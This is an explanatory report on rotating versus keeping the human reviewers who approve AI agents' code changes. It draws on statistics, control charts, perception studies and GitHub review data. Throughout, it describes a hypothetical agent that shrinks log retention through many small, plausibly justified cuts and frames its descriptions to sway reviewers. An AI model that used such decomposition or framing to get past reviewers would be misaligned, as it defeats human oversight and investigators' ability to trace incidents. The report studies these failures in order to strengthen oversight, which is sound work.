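# Rotating or Keeping the Human Reviewers of AI-Proposed Changes

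## Reviewing an AI system's changes one at a time

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it takes effect. The author used to be a colleague but is increasingly an AI system, which may be working on a company's product, the servers behind it, or the software that the AI system itself runs on. An organisation that requires a person to approve every change also has to decide whether to keep the same reviewer throughout or switch to a new one every so often. The choice matters most for harm that builds up gradually, through many changes that each looked fine to whoever approved it.

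In this report, the proposer is the AI system that submits the work. A change is one modification that the reviewer accepts or refuses as a unit. On code platforms such as GitHub, a change is a pull request. The approval gate is the point that no change may pass without a reviewer's consent.

The AI system submits a change with a written description of what it does and why. The platform compares the new version of each affected file with the current one and displays the lines that differ, called a diff. The reviewer reads the description and the diff, then approves the change, refuses it or asks for a revision. If the reviewer approves, the platform merges the change into the shared code and compares the next change with that merged version. The reviewer of the tenth change therefore sees how it alters the ninth version, but isn't shown how much the code had already changed between the first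 version and the ninth.

The laboratories' own figures give an idea of the scale. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, put the share of Google's new code that AI generates and engineers approve at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn. Anthropic, also reporting on itself, put the share of its merged code that its model Claude wrote at over 80% in May 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, and Claude's share of code contributions at over 90% in September, in a stock-market filing that Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* summarises. (The two Anthropic numbers may not measure the same thing: the May figure counts lines merged to production, while the filing, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, leaves "contribution" undefined.)

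Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used activity data from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different dates. They found that after firms adopted agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks on their own, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This shows that work has piled up at the review stage, though not necessarily that reviews have become more careful. Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck in its own engineering, and now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they can be merged.

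AI-proposed changes also may not get a human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% showed any human participation. The true share of human review is probably higher, because a maintainer can read and approve a change without leaving a comment. In repositories that received pull requests from both people and agents, visible human participation was 31% for people's pull requests and 30% for agents', which suggests that the lack of recorded human review reflects how these projects work in general. Companies may not be much stricter. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review, in which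 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. Rotating or keeping the human reviewer makes a difference only where a human decides whether to accept the change.

### Ninety days of logs

Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's servers. The servers keep activity logs of who signed in, which programs ran and what those programs read or changed, and they delete each entry after 90 days. Old entries are useful mainly for investigating problems that nobody noticed at the time. An investigator who learns of a break-in two months later can reconstruct it only if the entries from that time still exist.

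The agent proposes keeping logs for 81 days instead of 90, citing rising storage costs. The reviewer sees one number change in one file, decides that losing nine days matters little, and approves. Some weeks later the agent proposes 73 days, because nobody has looked up an entry older than ten weeks. Then it proposes 66, because shorter logs make searches faster. It justifies a later reduction with a privacy guideline that favours deleting personal data early, and another with a nightly backup that keeps overrunning. Each reason is plausible, and all of them may be true.

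Each change cuts the current retention period by 10%. The servers keep about 48 days of logs after six changes and about 25 after twelve (90 × 0.9¹² ≈ 25.4), a total reduction that no one approved. If the agent had asked at the start to go from 90 days to 25, the reviewer would have refused, or at least telephoned the security team. The fourth cut, to 59 days, puts the investigator's two-month-old entries out of reach, but on the screen it looked just like the third. The cuts also get smaller in days, from nine for the first to fewer than three for the last.

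This sequence of changes doesn't require bad intent. An agent with a standing instruction to save money could produce it without any goal concerning the logs, though an agent that aimed to get rid of the logs could produce it too. The reviewer may be unable to tell the two apart from the changes alone, and the missing logs hinder the investigator equally in both cases.

### Decomposition and framing

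The log story contains two separate problems. One is decomposition, which means splitting a result that reviewers would reject as a whole into several changes that each look acceptable. A reviewer could judge every change perfectly and still let the total through, because no single diff shows that 90 has become 25. Reviewing each change more carefully therefore doesn't solve the problem. The reviewer needs to see more of the sequence and then distinguish a slow trend from ordinary variation, which is partly a matter of arithmetic.

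The other problem is framing, the influence that the proposer's description and justification of a change have on the reviewer's judgement. It can affect the review of even a single change. For example, the agent could describe the first cut as "trim unused logs to reduce storage costs" or as "shorten the period in which staff can investigate an intrusion". Both descriptions are accurate and the diff is identical, but a reviewer might well approve one and question the other. The reviewer can see the relevant fact but gives it the wrong weight. Showing the reviewer more of the sequence does not help much with this, and may do harm if it consists of more descriptions by the same proposer.

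The two effects can reinforce each other. Describing every cut as "10% below the current setting" makes each cut sound small and also keeps the reviewer's attention on the current setting.

Both problems appear in recent work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The paper lists ten objections that bear on the argument from code oversight, including that a harmful result can be split across several changes so that "no single one stands out to the reviewers", and that the agent's own descriptions of its changes can sway reviewers.

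Barrett and colleagues mark both objections as "cancelled" because they changed the argument, not because they found that reviewers cope with the problems raised. RobotCorp's case had assumed, following an earlier Google DeepMind safety case, that oversight which works on human employees would work as well on an AI system. Barrett and colleagues withdrew that assumption for lack of evidence. Their replacement argument does not depend on a human reviewer being able to outwit the agent, so the two objections no longer apply. It relies on automated checks that the agent cannot alter, on analysis of the agent's whole history of changes, and on review by two people who first read a safety-relevant change without the agent's explanation.

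They also treat the two weaknesses separately, writing that the rules on independent reviewers protect against reviewers being influenced but not against reviewers missing things. This is a worked example to try out a method, and the evidence that the controls would work is still "to be gathered". The example is good evidence that safety engineers regard decomposition and framing as distinct reasons why human review can fail, but it doesn't show how often either one happens.

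### A new reviewer each term, or one throughout

An organisation worried about these problems can assign reviewers in two pure ways. Under rotation, each reviewer serves a short term, measured in successive changes or in time, and then hands over to a fresh reviewer, someone who has not judged earlier changes in the sequence. With terms of three changes, four people would review the twelve cuts to the logs. Under the alternative, a single continuing reviewer judges all twelve.

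One argument for rotation is that approving changes affects how a reviewer judges later ones. By the eighth cut, a continuing reviewer has approved seven changes of the same kind, and the eighth looks routine. (Whether scrutiny really declines with experience is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between reviewers.) Refusing the eighth cut would also mean questioning the previous seven, all of which the reviewer signed off. A fresh reviewer has no earlier approvals to defend and hasn't spent months building up goodwill towards a proposer whose work has so far caused no trouble. Rotation also limits the damage from any one person's blind spot. If a reviewer is too easily persuaded by arguments about storage costs, for example, that weakness affects only the three changes they review before someone else takes over.

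Defenders of continuity reply that somebody has to remember that the logs once went back 90 days. A continuing reviewer does, and may notice that the agent has now cited storage costs for the third time, although the first cut should have dealt with them. Such a reviewer has also had time to learn things that no diff shows, for example that the security team's investigations usually reach back two months. A continuing reviewer can also be asked to explain the whole fall from 90 days to 25, having approved every cut. Under rotation, each of the four reviewers can truthfully reply that they approved a single cut of about 27%, for reasons that seemed sound.

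Roughly, rotation protects the reviewer's judgement, which helps mainly with framing, while continuity lets the reviewer see more of the changes, which helps mainly with decomposition. The match is loose, though. A continuing reviewer who approves changes without thinking can see all twelve cuts and never add them up. A fresh reviewer may stop at the tenth cut because 31 days seems oddly short to someone who last worked at a company that kept logs for a year. That reviewer catches the accumulated result by comparing it with an outside standard, without knowing about the earlier cuts.

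Almost no research compares rotating reviewers with keeping the same ones for changes that an AI system proposes. Duma and colleagues recorded whether people or AI agents took part in each review, but not whether the same person judged successive changes. Barrett and colleagues specify a trial that would come closer. One group of reviewers would see the agent's explanations and another would not, and the experimenters would record how many faults each group caught and whether the catch rate dropped as reviewers worked through more changes. The trial would measure the effects of both framing and a long stint, but it has no group in which reviewers rotate, and it is only proposed as evidence that the fictional RobotCorp has yet to collect. Most of the evidence on rotation therefore has to come from other settings, such as factory inspection and financial auditing, where the work under review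 is quite different from a stream of small code changes.

### Replacing the person and keeping the record

An organisation can replace a reviewer and separately decide what the new reviewer gets to see. People debating rotation often confuse these decisions by assuming that a new reviewer knows nothing about earlier changes. The platform's version history normally holds every earlier value of the log setting, with its date and accompanying description. These records remain when the reviewer changes, although the previous reviewer's memory is lost.

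At the twelfth cut, a fresh reviewer who has only the diff sees the setting go from 28 days to 25. With the setting's history, the same reviewer can see in under a minute that it has fallen from 90. A continuing reviewer without the history has to rely on memory, and may remember that the setting was trimmed a few times but not that it was once 90, while one with the history has both memory and the record. Anyone who compares a fresh reviewer who has only the diff with a continuing reviewer who has the full history will conclude that continuity is better. But the history may account for most of the difference, so a fair comparison gives both reviewers the same record.

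However, the record cannot fully replace a reviewer's memory, because it shows what changed but often omits why the reviewer agreed. Duma and colleagues note that review decisions are harder to trace when reviewers leave no documented comments. If the first reviewer accepted 81 days only on the understanding that the cuts would stop there, and never wrote that down, the condition is lost when someone else takes over.

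Another difficulty is that the proposer wrote much of the record. A fresh reviewer who prepares by reading eleven earlier descriptions is reading the agent's own justifications, which can undermine the reviewer's independence. In RobotCorp's safety case, Barrett and colleagues give no evidential weight to descriptions, code comments and similar material from the agent unless someone re-establishes the point independently. For the logs, a history that meets this standard consists of only thirteen numbers with their dates, from 90 down to 25, which the platform can list without the agent's explanations.

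## How a slow trend across many changes becomes visible

Whether a reviewer notices a slow trend depends on what they compare each new version with. Suppose the reviewer of the log settings objects once the retention period has fallen by more than 20% from whatever they regard as normal. The agent cuts the period by 10% at a time, as before.

A reviewer who compares each proposal with the current setting sees a 10% cut every time and never objects, whether the agent makes twelve cuts or fifty. This reviewer has a moving baseline, meaning that they treat the last setting they approved as normal. Diffs make this more likely because they show only the latest step.

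Now suppose the reviewer compares each proposal with the setting on the day their term began, which was 90 days. The total reduction is 10% after one cut, 19% after two (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) and 27% after three. The reviewer objects at the third cut, when the agent proposes 66 days. Their tolerance, the diffs and the care they take in reading them are the same as before, so they object only because they are still comparing against 90.

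### How much drift a term lets through

The same reasoning works for cuts of any size. If each cut removes a share r of the current value, a share (1 − r)ⁿ of the original remains after n cuts. The total reduction exceeds a tolerance T when 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ is greater than T, and solving for n gives:

n > ln(1 − T) / ln(1 − r)

For a tolerance of 20% and cuts of 10%, the right-hand side is about 2.1, so the reviewer objects at the third cut. For cuts of 3% it is about 7.3, so the reviewer objects at the eighth.

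That is a problem if reviewers serve terms of six changes. Six cuts of 3% add up to 16.7%, which is within tolerance, and the next reviewer takes the current setting as the starting point. The first reviewer sees the period go from 90 days to 75, and the second from 75 to 62. Their successors leave it at 52, 43, 36 and finally 30 days. After 36 cuts the logs are a third of their original length, and none of the six reviewers has seen a reduction beyond their tolerance. A single reviewer who compared each new setting with the original 90 days would have objected at the eighth cut, at about 71 days.

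Reviewers who serve longer terms can detect slower drift. Over a term of m changes, a reviewer with tolerance T misses any steady cut smaller than 1 − (1 − T)^(1/m) per change. With a tolerance of 20%, a reviewer can detect steady cuts of about 7.2% or more per change over a term of three changes, 3.7% or more over six, and 0.9% or more over 24. Every finite term still leaves some slow drift unseen unless each reviewer hands on a fixed baseline, an approved earlier state against which reviewers compare every later state. This applies to continuing reviewers too, since they eventually change jobs.

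A longer term does slow the decline. A reviewer can let through a cut of just under 20% in each term, so five terms are enough to bring log retention from 90 days down to about 30, however long the terms are. Five terms of three changes each might pass in a month, while five terms of 24 changes could take years, and in that time someone may notice the short logs for another reason.

With a fixed baseline of 90 days and the same tolerance, the setting can't fall below 72 days without an objection, no matter how many people take turns reviewing. So at least where a single number captures the harm, catching the trend depends on the baseline rather than on how long a reviewer has served.

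Fixed baselines can also miss a slow trend. If the company has a good reason to keep logs for 60 days instead of 90, someone has to approve the whole reduction and make 60 the new baseline. If any reviewer can reset the baseline whenever it becomes inconvenient, it gradually turns into a moving one. A baseline also covers only the quantities that somebody thought to record. Suppose the retention period, the share of servers that keep logs and the share of events that each server records all fall by 19%. Each is within its tolerance, but only about 53% of the original log material is left (0.81³ ≈ 0.53).

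### Weak evidence in each change

The log setting is an unusually easy case because the reviewer can read the exact number. Many changes have no such number, such as one that slightly loosens an automated check or one that gives the agent access to a folder it could arguably do without. The reviewer has to judge how worrying each change seems, and harmless changes sometimes seem worrying too, so distinguishing a harmful sequence from a harmless one becomes a statistical problem.

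As a simple model, suppose a reviewer's impression of each change is a score, with higher scores for more worrying changes. Scores for harmless changes average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Scores in a harmful sequence have the same standard deviation but average 0.5. A single score is weak evidence, since about 31% of the changes in a harmful sequence look less worrying than the average harmless change. The harmful sequence has 16 changes, and reviewers flag a sequence if its total score is too high.

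The hit rate is the share of harmful sequences that reviewers flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sequences they flag. Any reviewer can raise the hit rate by objecting to everything, so a fair comparison holds the overall false-alarm rate constant, here at 5%.

Take a single reviewer with perfect memory:

- In a harmful sequence the 16 scores add up to 8 on average (16 × 0.5). Independent scatter grows only with the square root of the number of changes, so the total has a standard deviation of 4.
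- The harmful total therefore lies 2 standard deviations above the harmless one.
- To flag only 5% of harmless sequences, the reviewer has to set the threshold at 1.64 standard deviations.
- The average harmful total is 0.36 standard deviations above that threshold, which gives a hit rate of about 64%.

Suppose instead that four reviewers judge four changes each, without seeing one another's scores. Each reviewer's total in a harmful sequence averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2, so the harm shifts the total by only 1 standard deviation. Because any of the four could raise a false alarm, keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% means each may flag only 1.27% of harmless runs (1 − 0.95^(1/4)), which puts the threshold at 2.23 standard deviations. Each reviewer then catches a harmful run about 10.9% of the time, and the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.891⁴, or about 37%.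 With sixteen reviewers judging one change each, that chance falls to about 19%.

| Reviewers | Evidence in each total (standard deviations) | False alarms allowed per reviewer | Threshold (standard deviations) | Hit rate per reviewer | Overall hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, all 16 changes | 2.0 | 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 64% |
| Four, 4 changes each | 1.0 | 1.27% | 2.23 | 10.9% | 37% |
| Sixteen, 1 change each | 0.5 | 0.32% | 2.73 | 1.3% | 19% |

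Even if the four reviewers flagged more readily, they would catch fewer harmful sequences than a single reviewer with the same overall false-alarm rate. If each flagged 5% of harmless runs, their joint hit rate would rise to about 70%, but together they would flag 18.5% of harmless sequences. A single reviewer who flagged that many harmless sequences would catch about 87% of the harmful ones.

### When the single reviewer loses the advantage

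The 64% figure assumes that the continuing reviewer is as willing to object at the sixteenth change as at the first. If the reviewer has grown more tolerant and objects only at a higher total, their advantage over the four reviewers shrinks. It disappears when the threshold rises by about 0.7 standard deviations, from 1.64 to 2.34, because the continuing reviewer's hit rate then falls to 37%, the same as for the four.

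A rise of 0.7 standard deviations in the total is equivalent to scoring each change about 0.17 too low, when the real evidence in each harmful one is 0.5. The continuing reviewer therefore loses the lead over the four by overlooking about a third of the evidence on average.

The more tolerant reviewer raises fewer false alarms, about 1% instead of 5%, so the two arrangements aren't quite equal at the crossing point. But a reviewer could become less attentive without becoming more lenient. If the evidence they pick up falls from 0.5 to about 0.33 per change, their hit rate drops to 37% while their false-alarm rate stays at 5%. The model can't show whether real reviewers lose that much scrutiny.

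Some of the model's other assumptions favour the single reviewer too much. The most important is that errors are independent from one change to the next. Real people can be lenient or strict by temperament, and a lenient reviewer will underrate all sixteen changes, so one person's blind spot accumulates in the same way as the evidence. If a tenth of the variation in scores comes from such personal differences, the hit rate falls to about 35% for the single reviewer and about 31% for the four reviewers. At a fifth, the figures are 26% and 27%, so the single reviewer loses the advantage even though nobody's scrutiny has declined.

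Another assumption is that the four reviewers share nothing. If each passed on their total score, the fourth reviewer would hold the same sum as the single reviewer and could reach the same 64%. As with the baseline, the loss comes from information lost at the handover. It's harder to prevent here because a vague feeling that a change was slightly too generous usually isn't as easy to write down as a number such as 90.

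The model also spreads the evidence evenly. Suppose that fifteen changes are harmless and one carries evidence of 4 standard deviations. Sixteen separate reviewers would catch it about 90% of the time, while a reviewer who looked only at the total would catch it about 26% of the time, because the scatter in the other fifteen scores drowns it out. A sensible continuing reviewer would of course look at individual changes as well as the total. Still, memory is mainly an advantage against harm that someone has spread thinly, and adds little when a single change gives it away. (The value of 0.5 is itself only an illustration. Nobody has measured how much evidence a typical change in such a sequence carries.)

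### Control charts

Factories have long dealt with a similar problem. A machine that fills bottles may drift slowly away from its target while each bottle still looks normal. Engineers plot measurements on a control chart and stop the machine when the chart indicates a change. They can make that judgment after each measurement, rather than only after the sixteenth as in the model above. This is closer to the position of a reviewer at an approval gate.

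The older type is the Shewhart chart, which typically signals when a single measurement lies more than 3 standard deviations from the target. This chart uses only the current data point, as JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* explains, so it resembles a reviewer who judges each change on its own. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total. In the version for upward drift, the engineer takes each measurement's deviation from the target, subtracts a small allowance k, and adds the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, the engineer resets it to zero. The chart signals when the total exceeds a limit h.

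For example, with an allowance of k = 0.5, three deviations of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.9 standard deviations give running totals of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9. Because the allowance is subtracted each time, ordinary scatter tends to shrink the total, while a persistent drift makes it climb. The total is kept from falling below zero because nobody knows beforehand when a drift will begin. Otherwise, a long harmless period could build up a large negative total that hides the start of a harmful drift.

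Statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the number of measurements before the chart signals. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short when something is. JMP, which makes statistical software, gives these values for a Shewhart chart and for a CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Shift from the target (standard deviations) | Shewhart chart | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing wrong) | 370 | 465 |
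| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM chart signals a shift of half a standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster for shifts of 3 standard deviations or more. In the model of reviewers, likewise, adding up scores helped when the evidence was thinly spread, while looking at single changes worked better when one change was conspicuous. Maghsoodloo's course notes, *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (2013), describe detecting gradual shifts or trends as the CUSUM chart's main use.

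Even with a perfect record, however, a chart with these settings needs an average of 38 changes to detect the half-deviation shift, more than twice the sixteen in the example. One reason is that k is set to 0.5. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best k is half the shift that the engineer wants to catch, and a chart with that k detects the shift sooner than any other chart with the same false-alarm run length. A k of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of 1 standard deviation, and a k of 0.25 would suit the weaker drift. But a chart with a small k reacts slowly to large shifts, so the engineer has to decide in advance which kind of drift is more worrying. Reviewers make a similar decision, usually without noticing, when they judge how much suspicion is enough.

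Rotating reviewers corresponds to resetting the chart's total to zero with each new reviewer. Suppose each reviewer serves for four changes, with the same k and h as in the table. With a drift of half a standard deviation, each reviewer's total has roughly a 1% chance of reaching the limit before the handover. The reviewers could lower the limit to suit their short terms, but they would then raise more false alarms.

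Control charts also need a fixed target. If the engineer reset it to the latest measurement each time, a slow drift would never build up on the chart. The comparison with code review is limited, because a scale can measure a bottle's weight but the score for a code change exists only in the model. A proposer that pursued a harmful result might also adapt to reviewers' objections, whereas a worn machine doesn't respond to the chart. The run lengths are best read as what a careful record could achieve under good conditions, and they are little help in predicting how well an unaided person would do.

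### Whether people add up what they see

The single reviewer in the model remembers every change and weighs it correctly, but real reviewers may do neither. For years the obvious study to cite on this point was *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), in which participants did something very close to approving a sequence of changes.

In the first of four experiments, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected another person's estimate of the money inside. By approving, they declared that they honestly believed the estimate was accurate within 10%. The jar always held about $10. For one group, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14. From the eleventh round on, both groups saw the same estimates, all much too high. The group that had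 seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for the group that had seen the jump.

Participants had a reason to approve. They earned 4% of any estimate they accepted, or 56 cents on $14, and risked a $5 fine only in the 10% of cases that a computer checked. Approving a wildly inflated $14 estimate therefore earned 6 cents on average. To test whether beliefs had shifted too, Gino and Bazerman had 74 other participants approve estimates for twelve rounds and then make their own. These participants guessed $11.14 on average after the gradual rise, against $10.23 after the jump. This would suggest that a slow trend moves a reviewer's idea of what is normal, though the guesses stayed well below the $14 that participants had been shown.

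These results are now weak evidence. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original results. He said he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. His statement is on Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in Gino's joint papers came from. He also stated there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, that he never had access to the raw data, and that he does not have the data needed to reproduce the published results.

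The failed replication removes the best-known experimental support for the claim that gradual change affects approvers, though one failure doesn't disprove it. Anyone who argues for rotation on the ground that continuing reviewers shift their standards along with a trend needs other evidence.

A study of professional auditors gives that argument little support either. In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020) first tested whether financial executives were more willing to misreport earnings after a minor rule violation. They then asked auditors to evaluate executives' decisions under the same conditions. The auditors did not react to the gradual build-up, but they did assess a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a negative tone, for instance through an aggressive attitude to earnings.

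This result goes against the idea that a gradual path makes misconduct look more acceptable, because the auditors were no more lenient in that condition. It is also slightly worrying for anyone who relies on fresh reviewers with a good record, since a history of smaller violations apparently didn't put the auditors on their guard. Both readings are tentative because the auditors evaluated a case described to them and did not approve a long series of steps themselves. The experiment therefore can't show whether months of approvals would have dulled their judgement.

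### Watching a face grow older

Research on vision offers the cleanest comparison between people who follow a gradual change and people who see only its end. Manassi and Whitney (2022), in *Illusion of visual stability through active perceptual serial dependence*, showed one group a 30-second film of a young face that slowly grew older, then asked them to judge the age of the face in a still picture identical to the last frame. Another group saw only the still picture. The group that watched the film put the age at 20.2 years on average, while the other group put it at 25.5. The young face from the start of the film, shown on its own, got an average rating of 13 years.

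So the people with more information gave a less accurate answer. When the film ran backwards, from old to young, observers judged the young face to be 18.4 years old instead of 13, which rules out a general tendency to guess low. Manassi and Whitney attribute the effect to serial dependence, which makes what a person sees now look more like what they saw a moment ago. It was stronger when visual noise made the face harder to see, and it still affected judgements after a 15-second pause.

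One variation in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence* (Frey and Whitney, 2026) is closer to code review, where changes arrive as separate steps. When the face aged in six, four or two steps instead of continuously, the pull weakened as the steps became fewer and larger. Frey and Whitney suggest that such steps may draw attention to the change or make observers start again from a new reference.

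In a set of experiments, observers watched a cartoon couch slowly change colour for up to 40 seconds. In one experiment, only 43 of 198 observers said they had noticed the change. The length of exposure varied at random, so some of the others had seen too little of the change for it to be obvious. Across observers, the reported colour lagged behind the real one, and the error grew as the couch moved further from its original colour. A reviewer who was always one step behind would instead make an error of the same size however long the drift went on.

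Two further results bear on what a reviewer could do about it. Frey and Whitney repeated the test in a laboratory with twelve people who went through many trials and so knew that the colour would change. The bias remained but seemed smaller, although the laboratory version defined colour differently, which makes the sizes hard to compare. In another experiment, the couch turned into a boat of the same colour just as the question appeared. The average error fell from about 18 degrees on the colour wheel to about 6, and it no longer grew reliably with the length of the change. These observers had watched the same slow drift, so they could still judge the colour fairly well once it belonged to a different object.

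The film's audience resembles continuing reviewers in some ways, and the people who saw only the still picture resemble fresh ones. The experiments show that attentive people can watch an entire gradual change and still misjudge where it has ended up, so an organisation can't assume that a reviewer who has seen every change has kept track of the total. The experiments also fit the case of the newcomer who stops at 31 days, since someone who hasn't followed the trend isn't influenced by earlier states.

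The observers who saw only the end judged the face's age more accurately, but they had no way to know how much it had aged, or whether it had aged at all. Most people know roughly what a 25-year-old looks like, but far fewer know roughly how long a particular company should keep its logs or which folders an agent needs. Without such an outside standard, a fresh reviewer has only the diff, which shows a small change.

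The visual effect itself may also not carry over to reviewing. The pull lasts for seconds, whereas a reviewer may see successive changes days apart. *Serial Dependence*, a commentary in the journal eLife, notes that the effect occurs only when successive stimuli are reasonably similar, and *Two sources of bias explain errors in facial age estimation* adds that for some attributes the earlier face pushes judgements away from itself. Most importantly, a reviewer reads symbols, and nobody misreads 25 on a screen as 28 because the previous setting was 28. A continuing reviewer who misses the fall from 90 days to 25 has probably failed to recall the 90 or to think of comparing it with the 25, and an experiment on the perception of faces or colours can't measure how often that happens.

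## How scrutiny changes as reviewers gain experience with AI agents

In the statistical model, the single reviewer stayed ahead of four successive ones only while that reviewer's scrutiny held up. Whether it holds up in practice depends on habituation, a decline in scrutiny through repeated exposure that goes beyond what the evidence of quality justifies. Not every decline is habituation, since it is sensible to check a reliable proposer less closely than an unreliable one.

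### Four hundred repeat reviewers

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied the 400 people in the AIDev dataset who had reviewed at least ten AI agents' pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025. AIDev is a public collection of agents' pull requests to repositories starred by at least 100 users. The 400 reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews, a median of 17 each. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews by date into an early and a late half and compared the two.

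The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the early half to 36.8% in the late half, or from about 3.3 reviews per approval to 2.7. On GitHub a reviewer can approve, request changes or just comment, and one pull request may go through several rounds, so these figures don't mean that reviewers turned down most of the agents' work. Reviewers may have let through changes that they would once have refused, or they may have approved the same changes after fewer rounds of comments.

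The paper also gives a much larger figure, which comes from dividing reviewers' histories into tenths and pooling everyone's reviews.

| Comparison | Early | Late | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews, early half against late half | 30.1% | 36.8% | 6.7 |
| Average of the reviewers' own approval rates, same halves | 30.5% | 36.6% | 6.1 |
| Pooled reviews, first tenth against last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% | 14.5 |

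The 14.5-point difference between the first and last tenths is larger than the 6.7-point difference between the two halves, partly because those tenths are further apart than the midpoints of the halves. If approval rose steadily, a 6.7-point difference between the halves would mean a difference of about 12 points between the first and last tenths. The rest may well be noise, since approval fell in three of the nine steps from one tenth to the next and rose by almost 4 points in the final step.

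The paired difference of 6 to 7 points is safer to rely on because it compares each reviewer with their own earlier record, and its statistical test counts each reviewer once. The pooled figure depends mostly on busy reviewers, since the 173 people with at least 20 reviews wrote about three quarters of the total. A few very active reviewers who relaxed late on could therefore raise the pooled figure for the last tenth considerably.

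The smaller rise is itself an average across reviewers, of whom about 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. Half of a typical reviewer's record is eight or nine reviews, so one extra approval changes the approval rate for that half by about 12 points. The data therefore support a modest shift across the group, but each person has too few reviews to show which individuals relaxed.

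Reviewers also left fewer inline comments, which are comments on particular lines of code. The number fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those with a stable rate commented about as much as before. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of habituation, because they think a reviewer who had simply come to trust the agent would approve more often but still inspect the code as thoroughly.

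More approvals and fewer comments are weak evidence that reviewers are looking less carefully, because comments mostly record problems. A reviewer who finds fewer problems will approve more and comment less, however hard they look. A reviewer with good grounds for trust would also reasonably spend less effort on each change, so a drop in effort alone doesn't show whether the cause is habituation or sensible adjustment.

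The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading. Yu and colleagues suspect that a growing backlog caused the increase.

### Did the agents get better?

A rival explanation is that the agents improved during 2025 and reviewers noticed. Yu and colleagues made several checks relevant to this, the first using 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written in the same repositories. In January, the approval rate was 30.7% for agents' work and 37.8% for people's. By June, the rate for people's work had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents' work.

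These are monthly averages for a pool of reviewers and don't track individuals across both kinds of work. They make it unlikely that reviewers had become lenient about everything, but they don't favour habituation over better agents as the explanation, since both would produce the same divergence. It would also appear if teams began giving agents the easy jobs and keeping the hard ones, because agents' changes would become easier to approve and people's changes harder. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, which is slight evidence against this, although a ten-line change can be trivial or very difficult.

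Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date. For each of 343 reviewers, they estimated how the chance of approval varied with the number of earlier reviews and with the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them, while the date had no consistent effect. If software updates had been making the agents better for everyone, the date should have mattered more. But each reviewer's later reviews also have later dates, and about seventeen decisions per reviewer are very few for separating the two effects.

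Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, used data from the same collection to track the weekly share of each agent's closed pull requests that projects merged. Only Devin, Cognition AI's agent, improved steadily, by about 0.77 points a week over 32 weeks. The others remained largely stable. In Yu and colleagues' data, though, approval rose most clearly among reviewers of GitHub Copilot, by 9.1 points. The 3.8-point rise for Devin could have been chance.

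If Copilot had been getting better, reviewers new to it should have benefited too, and its overall merge rate should have risen. The overall rate stayed flat while approval rose among repeat reviewers, which suggests that the change came with the reviewers' experience. This is only a hint, because merging a pull request differs from approving it in one review, and Pinna and colleagues counted only pull requests that had received some outside response. Their Copilot records also begin on 19 May 2025 and cover 11 weeks, so many of the reviewers in a "seven-month" study may have had less than three months with the agent.

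Scrutiny may also change with experience for reasons other than habituation. A reviewer who also assigns the agent its tasks may learn which ones it handles well and how to describe them. The proposed changes they review will then actually be better, even though the agent is the same.

Comparisons between projects have a similar problem. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to fix slow software. Maintainers accepted 37% of an agent's fixes in repositories where it was new, and 70% in repositories that had already merged 20 or more of its pull requests. Growing trust could explain the gap, but so could selection, since maintainers who liked agents' work from the start will have merged more of it.

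Yu and colleagues found that repeat reviewers became somewhat more approving of agents' work. They lean towards habituation as the reason, but their evidence makes this only a reasonable suspicion. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how many faults reviewers missed early on and how many they missed later, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such measure.

### What a good record justifies

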